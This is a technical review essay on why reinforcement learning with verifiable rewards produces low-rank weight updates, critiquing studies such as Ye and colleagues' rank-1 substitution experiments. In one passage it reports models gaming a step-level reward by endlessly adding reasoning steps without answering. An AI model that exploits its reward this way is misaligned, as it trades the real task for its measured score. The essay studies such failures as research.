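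There is also a problem with the near-zero similarity that Ye and colleagues report between the whole adapter and the leading component. Their printed formula multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and takes the norm of the result, whereas cosine similarity takes the sum. For two identical 4,096 by 4,096 matrices whose entries are all equal, the printed formula gives 1/4,096 instead of 1. If they computed the similarity that way, a value near zero is no evidence that the adapter found a different direction.

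### How much a binary reward can convey

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why small adapters suffice by counting the bits of information each rollout provides. In a policy-gradient method, the update for a rollout is the gradient of its log-probability times its advantage. The current policy and the sampled text determine that gradient, so only the advantage can carry information about which answers are right. With a reward of 0 or 1, the advantage carries at most about one bit per rollout.

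A run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 128,000 rollouts. Each rollout is marked right or wrong, which conveys at most one bit about the correct answer, so the whole run conveys at most 128,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. If a quarter of the rollouts succeed, the limit falls to about 104,000 bits, because the verdicts are then partly predictable and convey less. A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, or 23 for each of the 128,000 bits. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks can store 2 bits per parameter, which would give this adapter about 47 times the capacity needed to store all 128,000.

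The argument explains why a small adapter can suffice, but not why the updates are concentrated. The sampled text determines the matrix for each update, and the reward bit sets only the sign and size of the step. For example, a single bit could determine whether to add the identity matrix, which has full rank, to the weights. If the rewards were coin tosses, the updates would carry no information about correct answers but could still have full rank.

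The limit is also high enough to allow memorisation. Storing one of 1,000 possible answers takes about 10 bits, so storing the answers to 7,500 problems takes about 75,000 bits. A run of this length could convey that much, and a rank-1 adapter could store many times more.

If the information in the reward sets the necessary rank, denser rewards should need larger adapters. Gernitis tested this consequence of the argument in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford student project. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO under three kinds of reward: one for the final answer, one for each reasoning step, and one for each token, based on agreement with a larger model. Each kind of reward had three runs at each of five ranks from 1 to 256 and three with all weights trained, for 54 runs in total.

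A rank-1 adapter did about as well as full training with all three kinds of reward. With answer rewards the scores were 55.0 and 55.3 per cent, with token rewards 42.7 and 42.0, and with step rewards the best scores during the run were 46.7 and 48.3. There were only 100 test problems, so differences of less than about 5 points mean little. Gernitis concludes that the counting argument is wrong, but the runs were too short to establish that. They produced 1,600 responses of at most 1,536 tokens, which at one bit per token is at most 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million parameters and could store about 2.2 million bits, so even the smallest adapter had enough capacity or nearly enough.

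All 18 runs with step rewards later collapsed to almost zero accuracy because the model learned to keep adding reasoning steps and stopped giving an answer. This happened both at rank 1 and in full training, so one direction per matrix is enough to exploit a reward.

### Staying close to the starting policy

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal argue that among the policies that solve a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning tends towards those with a small KL divergence from the starting policy. Reinforcement learning of this kind reweights responses the policy already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the policy towards text from other sources.

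Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, turn this closeness into a limit on the weights. If one step changes the policy by a KL divergence of at most K, then for small steps

$$\|\Delta W\|_F \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where μ is the smallest curvature, meaning how sharply the KL divergence rises, among the directions the step uses. A quarter of the KL divergence allows half the distance.

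The inequality limits the size of a step but not its rank. For example, 0.001 times the identity matrix is a tiny change of full rank. The limit is also loose in a large network, because the weights can move in many directions that hardly affect the output. In those directions μ is close to zero, so the weights can move a long way.

A preference for small updates can still produce low rank, but only when different prompts require similar changes to the layer's outputs. The outer-product argument also relied on this condition. Suppose the outputs for many inputs have to change by given amounts. The smallest update that achieves this has a rank no greater than the number of independent output changes. That rank is 1 if all the outputs have to shift in one direction, however many inputs there are, but it can be as high as the number of inputs if each input requires a different shift.

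### Away from the main directions of the original weights

To study where the changes fall in the original matrices, Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its stored bfloat16 value was the same before and after training, a stricter test than the fixed tolerance Mukherjee and colleagues used. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 per cent of the weights unchanged, while two reinforcement learning runs each left about 80 per cent unchanged. For Qwen3-14B-Base, the figures were 18.8 and 68.3 per cent. Across all the models, supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged and RLVR left 36 to 92 per cent.

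Rounding produces much of this sparsity. Most of it disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, so that fewer changes were too small to store. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity mostly disappears with 32-bit storage, without any improvement in performance.

Different training runs change the same weights more often than chance would predict. In pairwise comparisons of five runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, with different data and algorithms, 55 to 60 per cent of the weights that changed in at least one run changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. The changed weights form bands along rows in some matrices and columns in others. A strong leading component could produce these bands. Its entry in row i and column j is σ₁ times entry i of u₁ times entry j of v₁, so if only a few entries of u₁ are large,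 the visible changes lie in a few rows.

Zhu and colleagues' own explanation is that the pretrained model steers updates away from its principal directions. These are the leading singular directions of the original weights, where a small change would disturb the output most. RLVR barely rotated those directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. RLVR's updates also avoided the entries that dominate a low-rank approximation of the original matrix.

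Both comparisons partly reflect the sizes of the updates and the weights. Any sufficiently small update leaves the leading directions of a matrix almost unchanged, and in Cai and colleagues' experiments the supervised update was about a thousand times as large as the DAPO one. The entries that dominate the approximation also tend to be large weights, which need a larger change before their stored values move. Comparison with a random update of the same norm and rounding would show how much avoidance remains after these effects.

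As a causal test, Zhu and colleagues rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the function the model computed. They rotated the coordinates of some matrices and, in one of the layers, reordered the attention heads, then trained the model again. In the rewritten layers, the overlap between the weights that changed in this run and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level, while in the untouched layers it stayed high. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates.

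However, a rotation mixes the entries of a matrix, so an update with the same effect would change different entries. Unless the changes are first mapped back to the old coordinates, the overlap should drop whether or not training avoids the principal directions. The test does show that which entries change depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. A rotation leaves the update's singular values unchanged, though, so a rank-1 update still has rank 1.

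Experiments that freeze some weights and train the rest give better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the non-principal and small weights, about 70 per cent of the total, the KL divergence stayed close to that of full training and the final accuracy was comparable. Training only the half they classed as principal gave the slowest progress and much lower accuracy.

An update can avoid the principal directions of the original weights and still have a leading direction of its own, because the two belong to different matrices. For example, if the original weights are diag(10, 1) and the update is diag(0, 0.1), the update has rank 1 and lies entirely outside the principal direction, which is unchanged in the sum, diag(10, 1.1). Avoiding the principal directions limits where an update can go, but the update may still use anywhere from one to thousands of the remaining directions.

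### The smallest adapters that work

The experiments in *LoRA Without Regret* are more direct evidence that small adapters suffice than its counting argument is. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on the MATH problems, trying a range of learning rates for each rank and for full training. At its best learning rate, even rank 1 reached the same peak performance as full training, within the noise of the runs. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics. On Qwen3-8B-Base, with a larger and harder dataset, the learning curves were again almost identical, as were the AIME results. In supervised fine-tuning on large datasets, by contrast, learning slowed at low ranks as the adapter ran out of capacity.

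Rank 1 still means millions of parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix by

$$\Delta W = U\Sigma\,(v_1P_1 + \dots + v_kP_k)\,V^{\top}$$

where U, Σ and V hold the two leading singular components of the original matrix and the P are fixed random 2 by 2 matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v, and many matrices can share the same ones. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

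| Model | Start | Smallest adapter | Hundreds of parameters | About 100,000 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | – | 43.7 (196) | 55.0 | 59.5 |

For the 7-billion-parameter instruction model, training an adapter with 13 parameters produced two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. For the smaller model, a 16-parameter adapter produced less than a third of the gain from full training. For the mathematical model, 196 parameters also produced less than a third, but 392 produced 70 per cent.

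The headline result, 91 per cent on GSM8K with 13 parameters, is less certain. The untrained model's score is 76 per cent in the text but 88.2 per cent in the results table, which takes its starting scores from another paper, so the gain is either 15 points or less than 4. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached 83 per cent.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, such as by making its answers longer. This fits the earlier finding that a good opening sentence produces much of the gain. It would also explain why different prompts require similar changes. But Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Their tests covered only mathematics.

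Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold 208 bits, enough for about 20 three-digit answers, so an adapter of this size cannot memorise its training set. One can turn this into a guarantee. If an adapter has b bits and training uses n randomly drawn problems, then with 95 per cent probability the true success rate is below the training success rate by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

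With 208 bits and 7,500 problems, this bound is 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With the 48 million bits of a rank-1 adapter, it is about 47, which guarantees nothing because a success rate cannot fall by more than 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) obtains similar bounds using TinyLoRA with as little as one trained number. The protection comes from storing few bits rather than from low rank itself.

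TinyLoRA works entirely within the leading singular directions of the original weights, which Zhu and colleagues say RLVR avoids. Its success shows that a model can get much of the gain through those directions, even if ordinary training avoids them.

### Why the rank experiments disagree

Other studies report that low ranks fail or that high ranks destroy the policy. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, each for at most 24 hours on one GPU. They report that rank 8 consistently failed. Rank 256 raised DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, from 28.9 to 40.0 per cent on AIME 2024. But in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, rank 256 made accuracy on MATH-500 collapse, while lower ranks mostly left it unchanged.

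*Structure Over Scale* describes a sharper version of the second effect. Under one GRPO recipe, raising the rank past a threshold made the policy collapse abruptly, and it did not recover. The study attributes this to high-rank adapters letting the optimiser satisfy a sparse binary reward through degenerate solutions, without coherent reasoning. If so, the reward should stay high while accuracy falls. But in the collapses that Khan and colleagues observed, the training reward deteriorated too, which looks more like an optimisation failure than overfitting.

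In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) found neither effect when they trained models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K at ranks from 4 to 128. KL divergence rose roughly tenfold from the low ranks to the high ones, but accuracy hardly changed.

| Study | Ranks | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1 to 512 across its experiments | Best of several for each condition | Rank 1 matches full training |
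| Gernitis | 1 to 256 | One for adapters, one for full training | Rank 1 matches full training |
| Rottman and colleagues | 4 to 128 | The same throughout | Accuracy flat, KL divergence rises |
| Khan and colleagues | 8, 64, 256 | The same throughout | Rank 8 fails; rank 256 helps or ruins |

Learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r rank-1 terms, and at the first step each term changes by the same expected amount. Standard implementations divide the sum by r, so early training looks the same at every rank. The formula Khan and colleagues print omits this division. Without it, the first change at rank 256 would be 32 times as large as at rank 8, which could make rank 8 look too weak and rank 256 destructive in models that were already well trained. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a lower learning rate or a different scaling might have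 prevented the collapses.

The same confusion affects comparisons with full training. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full training, but Rottman and colleagues used one rate for both. When they trained a small Gemma model without a KL penalty, the reward fell to zero with full training but stayed high with LoRA at rank 16. They credit the low-rank constraint, but a rate that suits LoRA may have been too high for full training.

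Khan and colleagues' positive results also have problems. They used one random seed per setting and a limit of 3,584 tokens. DeepScaleR's responses averaged about 3,150 tokens at the start, so some of its gain may come from finishing within the limit, and Khan and colleagues themselves suggest that the model learned to be concise. For two other models, all nine competition scores changed by no more than 0.1 points after training, although their MATH-500 accuracy had risen. Sampling noise alone should produce larger differences, so the final evaluation may have used the untrained models by mistake.

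Batch size is a weaker explanation. *Structure Over Scale* observed the collapse at moderate batch sizes, but larger batches and larger groups did not reliably prevent it. Gernitis used only 16 responses per step, and a rank-256 adapter still scored 54.7 per cent with answer rewards, so small batches are not enough to cause a collapse. Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full training, but this was in supervised fine-tuning, and the effect was the same at every rank.

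The effective rank of an update, roughly the number of directions it uses, does not by itself predict failure. In *Structure Over Scale*, a failed model with a rank-256 adapter could have a higher effective rank than a working one with a rank-64 adapter. DoRA and QuanTA, the two adapter designs whose updates had a high effective rank, stayed stable under a wider range of settings than LoRA.

PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts the adapter from the principal components of the original weights. Zhu and colleagues predicted that this would work poorly for RLVR. In their tests, PiSSA gave no clear gain over plain LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports that PiSSA and MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest components, can do worse than plain LoRA and become unstable.

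Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *GeoRA*, built an adapter on Zhu and colleagues' theory. GeoRA keeps only the entries of the original matrix that are small, either in the matrix itself or in its low-rank approximation, and sets the rest to zero. It starts the adapter from the leading components of what remains, then subtracts the adapter from the frozen weights so that the model is unchanged at the start. At rank 16, the results for Qwen3-8B were as follows:

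| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 11.7 | 71.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 19.6 | 19.6 | 75.6 |
| PiSSA | 22.5 | 20.4 | 74.4 |
| GeoRA | 23.8 | 21.7 | 78.0 |
| All weights | 23.3 | 22.1 | 78.4 |

GeoRA roughly matched full training. But PiSSA, whose starting point should have hurt its performance, beat plain LoRA on both AIME tests here and on all four mathematics benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B. It collapsed only with an aggressive learning rate on a smaller model. These results therefore support the GeoRA method more than the theory behind it.

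Plain LoRA's deficit also contradicts *LoRA Without Regret*, which found no gap with the same starting model and collection of problems. A learning rate too low for plain LoRA would produce such a deficit. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B, starting GeoRA from random components instead of the leading ones lowered its average accuracy only from 25.4 to 24.6 per cent. Initialisation seems mainly to affect how high a learning rate the adapter can tolerate. To settle whether high rank itself is harmful, researchers would need to train one of the models that collapsed with several seeds, tuning the learning rate separately at each rank.

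## The argument from low-rank updates to implicit reward overfitting

One component per matrix may account for most of the gain in reasoning. In May 2026, Ye and colleagues proposed that the rest of the update raises the training reward without helping on new problems, a condition they named implicit reward overfitting. Their evidence comes from training runs in which they repeatedly deleted everything except the leading component of each matrix's update.

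### Periodic rank-1 substitution

Each run begins as ordinary GRPO. After ten steps, the researchers subtract the starting weights from the current ones, decompose the difference for each matrix and keep only its rank-1 component. They add that component to the starting weights and resume training. They repeat this every ten steps, each time decomposing the whole update accumulated since the start. They call this periodic rank-1 substitution and compare it with uninterrupted GRPO in two settings.

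| | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Rollouts per problem | 8 | 8 |
| Problems per update | 32 | 32, in 16 batches of 2 |
| Time on one GPU | 6 hours | 20 hours |

In Countdown, the model has to reach a target by combining three or four given numbers. For example, it can make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 7 + 5. The researchers set aside the last 1,000 problems of the dataset for testing.

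In both settings, uninterrupted GRPO earned a much higher training reward but only slightly higher test accuracy. The paper plots these gaps without giving numerical values. Its introduction says that the result holds on "a significant portion of datasets" and names three algorithms, but the experiment covers only two datasets and one algorithm, GRPO.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. One component per matrix carries nearly all of the gain in reasoning.
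2. The substitution removes the other components and does not otherwise disturb training.
3. It lowers the training reward a lot and test accuracy only a little.
4. Training reward and test accuracy measure the same ability, first on training problems and then on new ones.
5. The removed components therefore raise the reward on the training problems without improving performance on new ones.

### Did the model see any problem twice?

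On Countdown, the model almost certainly never trained on the same problem twice. The public dataset has about 490,000 problems, so a single pass at 32 problems per step takes more than 15,000 steps. To finish a pass in six hours, one GPU would have had to sample 256 responses and update a 7-billion-parameter model every 1.4 seconds. Ye and colleagues do not state the number of steps, but their appendix shows singular values at ten-step intervals up to step 80. At that point, a run has used 2,560 problems, about 0.5% of the dataset. Problems could have recurred only if the researchers trained on a small subset, and they do not mention doing so.

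This casts serious doubt on the conclusion, because implicit reward overfitting can hardly occur unless problems are repeated. If every problem is new, a lower reward under substitution means worse performance on new Countdown problems, at least under the training conditions. The test problems come from the same source, so they should show the same deficit. If they don't, either the two curves measure different things or random variation has hidden the deficit.

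Training on GSM8K could repeat problems. One pass through its 7,473 training problems takes about 234 updates, which would fit in 20 hours at one update every five minutes. But a run of 80 updates would have covered only about a third of the problems. Memorisation could therefore explain the Llama result only if that run was long enough to start a second pass.

### Different sampling, different rewards

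For the rollouts, the model sampled each token from the most probable ones, which together held 95 per cent of the probability. The paper does not report how the model generated its answers for the test curves. If it used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, reward and accuracy could diverge without overfitting. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60 per cent of samples and its greedy answer is already right. Training that raises this rate to 95 per cent adds 0.35 to the average reward for the problem but leaves its test score unchanged.

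Such differences can be large. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base on new counting problems. Before any training, it solved 67.3 per cent of them when it took the most probable token at each step, but only 42.5 per cent of sampled attempts succeeded. Chaudhry then trained the model with a reward that ignored correctness and paid for any complete response with an explicit final answer. Sampled accuracy rose to 60.3 per cent, while accuracy with the most probable token fell to 63.7. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the test problems were new and the reward contained no information about correct answers. (This was a single run.)

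Ordinary RLVR may have a similar effect. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improves performance on the easy ones. The most probable answer to an easy problem is often already right, so answering more consistently raises the sampled reward more than the test score.

The training reward may also include terms that the test leaves out. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained the same Qwen model with a reward that gave 0.1 for format and 0.9 for accuracy. They sampled at temperature 1 during training but chose the most probable token at each step during validation, so the two scores differed in both reward terms and token selection. A Countdown scoring program in a GitCode repository has a default format score of 0.1, which such programs usually give to a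 wrong answer in the right form. Ye and colleagues do not list their reward terms. Partial credit of this size could explain a gap of at most 0.1 in mean reward.

The timing of the tests also affects how their results compare with the training reward. Suppose each substitution lowers the success rate from 60 to 50 per cent, and the next ten steps restore it evenly. The average training reward would then be 0.55, but a test just before the next substitution would give 60 per cent. The paper does not specify when in the cycle the tests took place.

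### What the substitution does to training

The substitution probably enlarges the component it keeps, contrary to premise 2, which is that it only removes components. Ye and colleagues rescale the leading component to the norm of the full update when they build a rank-1 model, but do not say whether they also rescaled it during training.

If they did, the direction found in the first ten steps would tend to persist. Suppose those steps produce an update of norm 1, and training restarts from a single component of the same norm. The next ten steps add another update of about norm 1. If it resembles the DAPO update that Cai and colleagues measured, its leading component has a norm of only about 0.2, too small to displace the old one at the next decomposition. The substitution then discards most of what the model learned in steps 11 to 20, and rescaling moves the weights further along the old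 direction, to a norm of about 1.4 if the two updates are perpendicular. After eight such rounds, the norm would be about 2.8.

This rescaling resembles the method of Wei and colleagues, who moved models further along an early direction and nearly matched the test accuracy of full training, although they used at least 50 steps to find the direction. Rescaling could explain why substitution reduces test accuracy so little. Without it, each substitution would shorten the update to about a fifth of its length and undo most of the training.

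The optimiser, AdamW, adds another disturbance. It moves the weights according to a running average of recent gradients, and with the setting used here each new gradient makes up a tenth of that average. If the researchers kept the average after a substitution, 90 per cent of it at the next step would come from gradients computed before the substitution. After ten steps, when the next substitution is due, 35 per cent of it would still come from those gradients.

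Clearing the average instead makes the first AdamW step after a reset change every weight by the full learning rate. When gradients are mostly noise, a typical later step is only about 0.23 times as large, so every ten-step window would begin with an unusually large step. The paper does not report which option the researchers chose, and either could lower the reward.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem elsewhere in the paper. Safety scores fell after periodic substitution, and they suspected that the frequent manual changes to the weights might be responsible, so they repeated the safety comparison with a single extraction after training. They report no such check for the training reward.

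Rank-1 adapters provide a cleaner comparison because they restrict the update to one component per matrix without resets. In *Structure Over Scale*, Qwen3-8B reached 79.3 per cent on hard mathematics problems with a rank-1 adapter. This tied with rank 4 for the best result among eight ranks, while rank 64 reached 73.1 per cent and ranks 128 and 256 collapsed. These results come from one seed, but Thinking Machines Lab also found that rank-1 adapters learned about as well as full training. Restricting the update to rank 1 therefore need not impair learning.

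An adapter's direction is learned and can change during training, so these results do not show what the leading component of an unrestricted update would do. But they make the resets a more likely cause of the low reward than the rank limit. Ye and colleagues do not report the rewards for their own rank-1 adapters.

### The evidence for the leading component, and chance

Premise 1 is weakest at the start of training, when the first substitutions take place, because the rank-1 component is then slightly less effective than the full update. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because the gradients have not yet settled into a stable direction. Several of the other components also improve reasoning when tested alone, so substitution removes useful changes as well as any noise.

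Chance could account for much of the small difference in test accuracy. The paper reports no repeated runs. In Chaudhry's experiments, the scores from three runs of the same GRPO recipe had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1.7 or 3.9 points, depending on the training problems. With a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Evaluating the same run on another machine changed its score by as much as 2.3 points. A small gap between two runs is therefore compatible with no true difference or with a true loss of several points.

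The gap in training reward is more secure, since it appeared with two models and two datasets. Its cause is what remains uncertain.

### A narrower claim, and how to test it

A narrower claim remains plausible: the removed components make the model's sampled answers more reliable without much improving its most probable answer. This would explain why the difference was large in training reward but small on the test, even if no problem appeared twice. It also fits the researchers' suggestion that RLVR over-optimises how the model samples. But this effect would not be overfitting, because the extra reliability would extend to new problems. The effect could contribute to falling pass@k, which the experiment did not measure.

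To separate the explanations, one could score both finished models on used and reserved problems from the same source, with the same sampling settings and a reward of 1 or 0. The question is whether the advantage of uninterrupted GRPO is larger on the used problems:

$$D = \big(R_{\text{full}}^{\text{used}} - R_{\text{rank 1}}^{\text{used}}\big) - \big(R_{\text{full}}^{\text{new}} - R_{\text{rank 1}}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

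If the fully trained model scores 75 per cent on training problems and 60 per cent on new ones, and the rank-1 model scores 60 per cent on both, D is 15 points. Implicit reward overfitting requires D to be positive. If each model answers 1,000 problems of each kind once, the standard error of D is at most about 3.2 points. Testing the models again, with the most probable token chosen at each step, would distinguish greater consistency from better learning.

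| Explanation | Lead of full GRPO on used problems, sampled | Lead on new problems, sampled | Lead on new problems, most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward overfitting | Large | Near zero | Near zero |
| More consistent sampling | Large | Large | Near zero |
| Learning slowed by the resets | Large | Large | Large |

Two more controls, each needing several seeds, would test the effect of the procedure itself. The first would interrupt training every ten steps and treat the optimiser in the same way, but keep the full update. The second would shrink the full update to the length of its rank-1 component. If either control lowered the reward as much as the substitution did, removing the other components could not be the reason for the drop.

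Removing the components once, from a finished GRPO model, would avoid the resets altogether. Nguyen and colleagues found that RLVR models often behave almost like a linear approximation around the starting model:

$$z(x) \approx z_0(x) + \nabla z_0(x)\cdot\Delta W$$

Here z stands for the scores from which the model computes token probabilities, and z₀ for the same scores in the starting model. If ΔW is the sum of two parts, their effects on these scores add up, so removing one part shows how much it contributed. Accuracy does not add up this way, because if either part alone is enough to make the right answer the most probable, removing one of them leaves accuracy unchanged even though both contributed.

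No replication or detailed reply seems to have appeared by December 2026. Wei and colleagues cite the paper only when summarising related work. They use results on other benchmarks to argue that their extrapolated models had not merely memorised the MATH training problems. They do not compare those models' rewards on training problems and new ones, which would test the claim of implicit overfitting with little effort.

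### One spike and a long tail

Ye and colleagues also ranked the singular values of each matrix's update from largest to smallest. They report that in all the models the first value is large, and the values after it fall rapidly at first and then go through a long, almost linear decline. They infer from the regularity of this decline that training produces the smaller components systematically rather than as random noise.

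Random noise, however, produces almost the same tail. For a large square matrix of independent random entries, random-matrix theory gives these singular values:

| Position in the ordered list | Share of the largest value |
|---|---|
| First | 100% |
| 5% of the way down | 88% |
| 25% | 63% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 20% |
| Last | 0% |

The values fall quickly at first and then almost in a straight line. This shape hardly depends on how the entries are distributed, so finding it in every layer and model is not evidence against noise. By "heavy-tailed", the researchers seem to mean that the many small values together hold most of the squared norm. The term usually describes distributions where extremely large values are unusually common, which does not apply here.

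A singular value well above the rest is a better sign of structure. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual model, in which a few strong directions are added to random noise. Each direction whose strength exceeds a threshold produces a singular value outside the range expected from noise. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, use a cut-off based on this theory. For a square matrix, the cut-off is 2.86 times the median singular value, about 15 per cent above the largest value that noise alone would produce.

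By this standard, the leading component is often real, but it stands out more in some matrices than in others. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, the second singular value is at most 70 per cent of the first in 20 of the 196 matrices across the model's 28 layers, according to an appendix to the paper by Ye and colleagues. In the clearest cases, the second value is 42 to 45 per cent of the first.

The tail could still matter to the model even if its spectrum looks like noise, because singular values describe the sizes of the components and not their directions. Comparing the tails of two runs that differ only in their random seed would show whether the same directions recur. A dominant leading component also does not show that training succeeded. In *Structure Over Scale*, the high-rank adapters that collapsed had concentrated their updates in relatively few directions.

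The spectrum can also be used to estimate how much rescaling enlarges the leading component. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B-R1, the singular values of the 3,584 by 3,584 attention output matrix level off at about 40 per cent of the first. If everything after the first value is noise, the norm of that noise is (0.40/2) × √3,584, or about 12, times the leading singular value. Rescaling the leading component to match the norm of the full update would then make it about 12 times as large. The average share that Cai and colleagues found in their DAPO update gives a factor of about 5.

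### What happens to other abilities

To find out what the removed components do, Ye and colleagues took five published models and replaced each update once with its rescaled rank-1 component. They then tested instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro) and multiple-choice questions about safety (SafetyBench). The first row shows the scores of the model from which Qwen2.5-7B-R1 started. Every other entry gives the score before and after the replacement.

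| Model | IFEval | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (untouched) | 78.7 | 74.6 | 45.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2 → 74.6 | 74.3 → 71.2 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7 → 31.6 | 78.0 → 74.8 | 60.1 → 57.2 | 82.3 → 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4 → 46.7 | 86.5 → 83.4 | 68.3 → 64.5 | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-DAPO-Math | 52.0 → 55.0 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 62.4 → 58.9 | 54.9 → 51.1 |
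| Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 | 60.9 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 67.8 | 35.4 → 41.9 | 45.2 → 66.1 |

For the four Qwen-based models, 15 of the 16 scores fell, by 2.6 to 7.2 points. The paper gives margins of about 1 to 2 points without saying what they represent, so some individual losses are uncertain. The consistency across models is better evidence that the replacement harms performance.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the removed components preserve general abilities and prevent forgetting. (In their concluding section they attribute this role to the rank-1 component instead, evidently by mistake, since that contradicts the table and the rest of the paper.) Cai and colleagues had suggested instead that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because its updates are approximately low-rank.

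The original model's score does not fit well with the idea that the tail is needed to preserve ability. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has neither the leading component of the update nor the tail, and it scores 78.3 on SafetyBench. It scores 77.4 with the full update and 73.2 with only the leading (rank-1) component. The abilities were therefore already in the starting weights, so the tail cannot be where the model stores them. At most, the tail counteracts damage from the leading component.

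A simpler explanation is that the enlargement causes the damage. The rescaled component lowers the SafetyBench score by 5.1 points from that of the untouched model. If damage is proportional to size and rescaling made the component five times as large, then at its trained size the component lowered the score by about 1.0 point. If rescaling made it 12 times as large, the drop was about 0.4 points. The fully trained model lost 0.9 points, so in either case the tail need not have prevented much damage. Damage may not be proportional to size, but moving too far along a leading direction can be harmful. When Wei and colleagues extrapolated Qwen3-8B to step 1,000 from only the first 50 or 75 steps, the model became far worse at mathematics than it was before training. With longer windows, it stayed above its starting accuracy.

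On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, full training raised Qwen2.5-7B-R1's score by 7.9 points over the untouched model, and the rank-1 version kept 4.6 of them. Either the tail contributed part of this gain, or the enlarged component lowered the score by about three points, as it did on MMLU. Many MMLU-Pro questions require reasoning, so a contribution from the tail would count against the premise that the leading component carries nearly all of the reasoning gain.

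Experiments with supervised fine-tuning support the amplification explanation, because they remove the tail without enlarging the remaining components. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each, then deleted the tail, which was every component below their noise cut-off. On average, this reversed 81 per cent of the losses on other benchmarks, kept 73 per cent of the incidental gains and retained 97 per cent of the accuracy on the fine-tuned task. It also restored safety behaviour that fine-tuning had weakened.

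That is the opposite of what Ye and colleagues infer, but the comparison is imperfect because supervised updates are much larger than RLVR updates and the cut-off can keep many components instead of one. Part of the recovery may also come from making the update smaller. When Abro and Tahir moved all the weights part of the way back to the starting model, they reversed 76 per cent of the damage but kept only 56 per cent of the incidental improvements. They also cite Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found that LoRA fine-tuning adds strong new singular directions and that these cause forgetting.

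Llama3.1-8B-Thinking-R1 is the exception in the table, with gains of 6 points on both knowledge tests and 21 on SafetyBench. Ye and colleagues note that it is the only one of the five models not trained exclusively with RLVR. Its developer applied supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO, then fine-tuning on the reasoning of a stronger model. They think the leading component therefore contains more than the reasoning gain, and that extracting it may reduce forgetting in such a model.

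This agrees with the results of Abro and Tahir, but it means that the removed components do not protect general abilities under every kind of training. The exception also limits the amplification explanation, because the rescaled component did less harm here than the full update. The rank-1 version may have lost the reasoning gain along with the damage, but the paper gives no mathematics score for it and says keeping the reasoning would be hard to guarantee.

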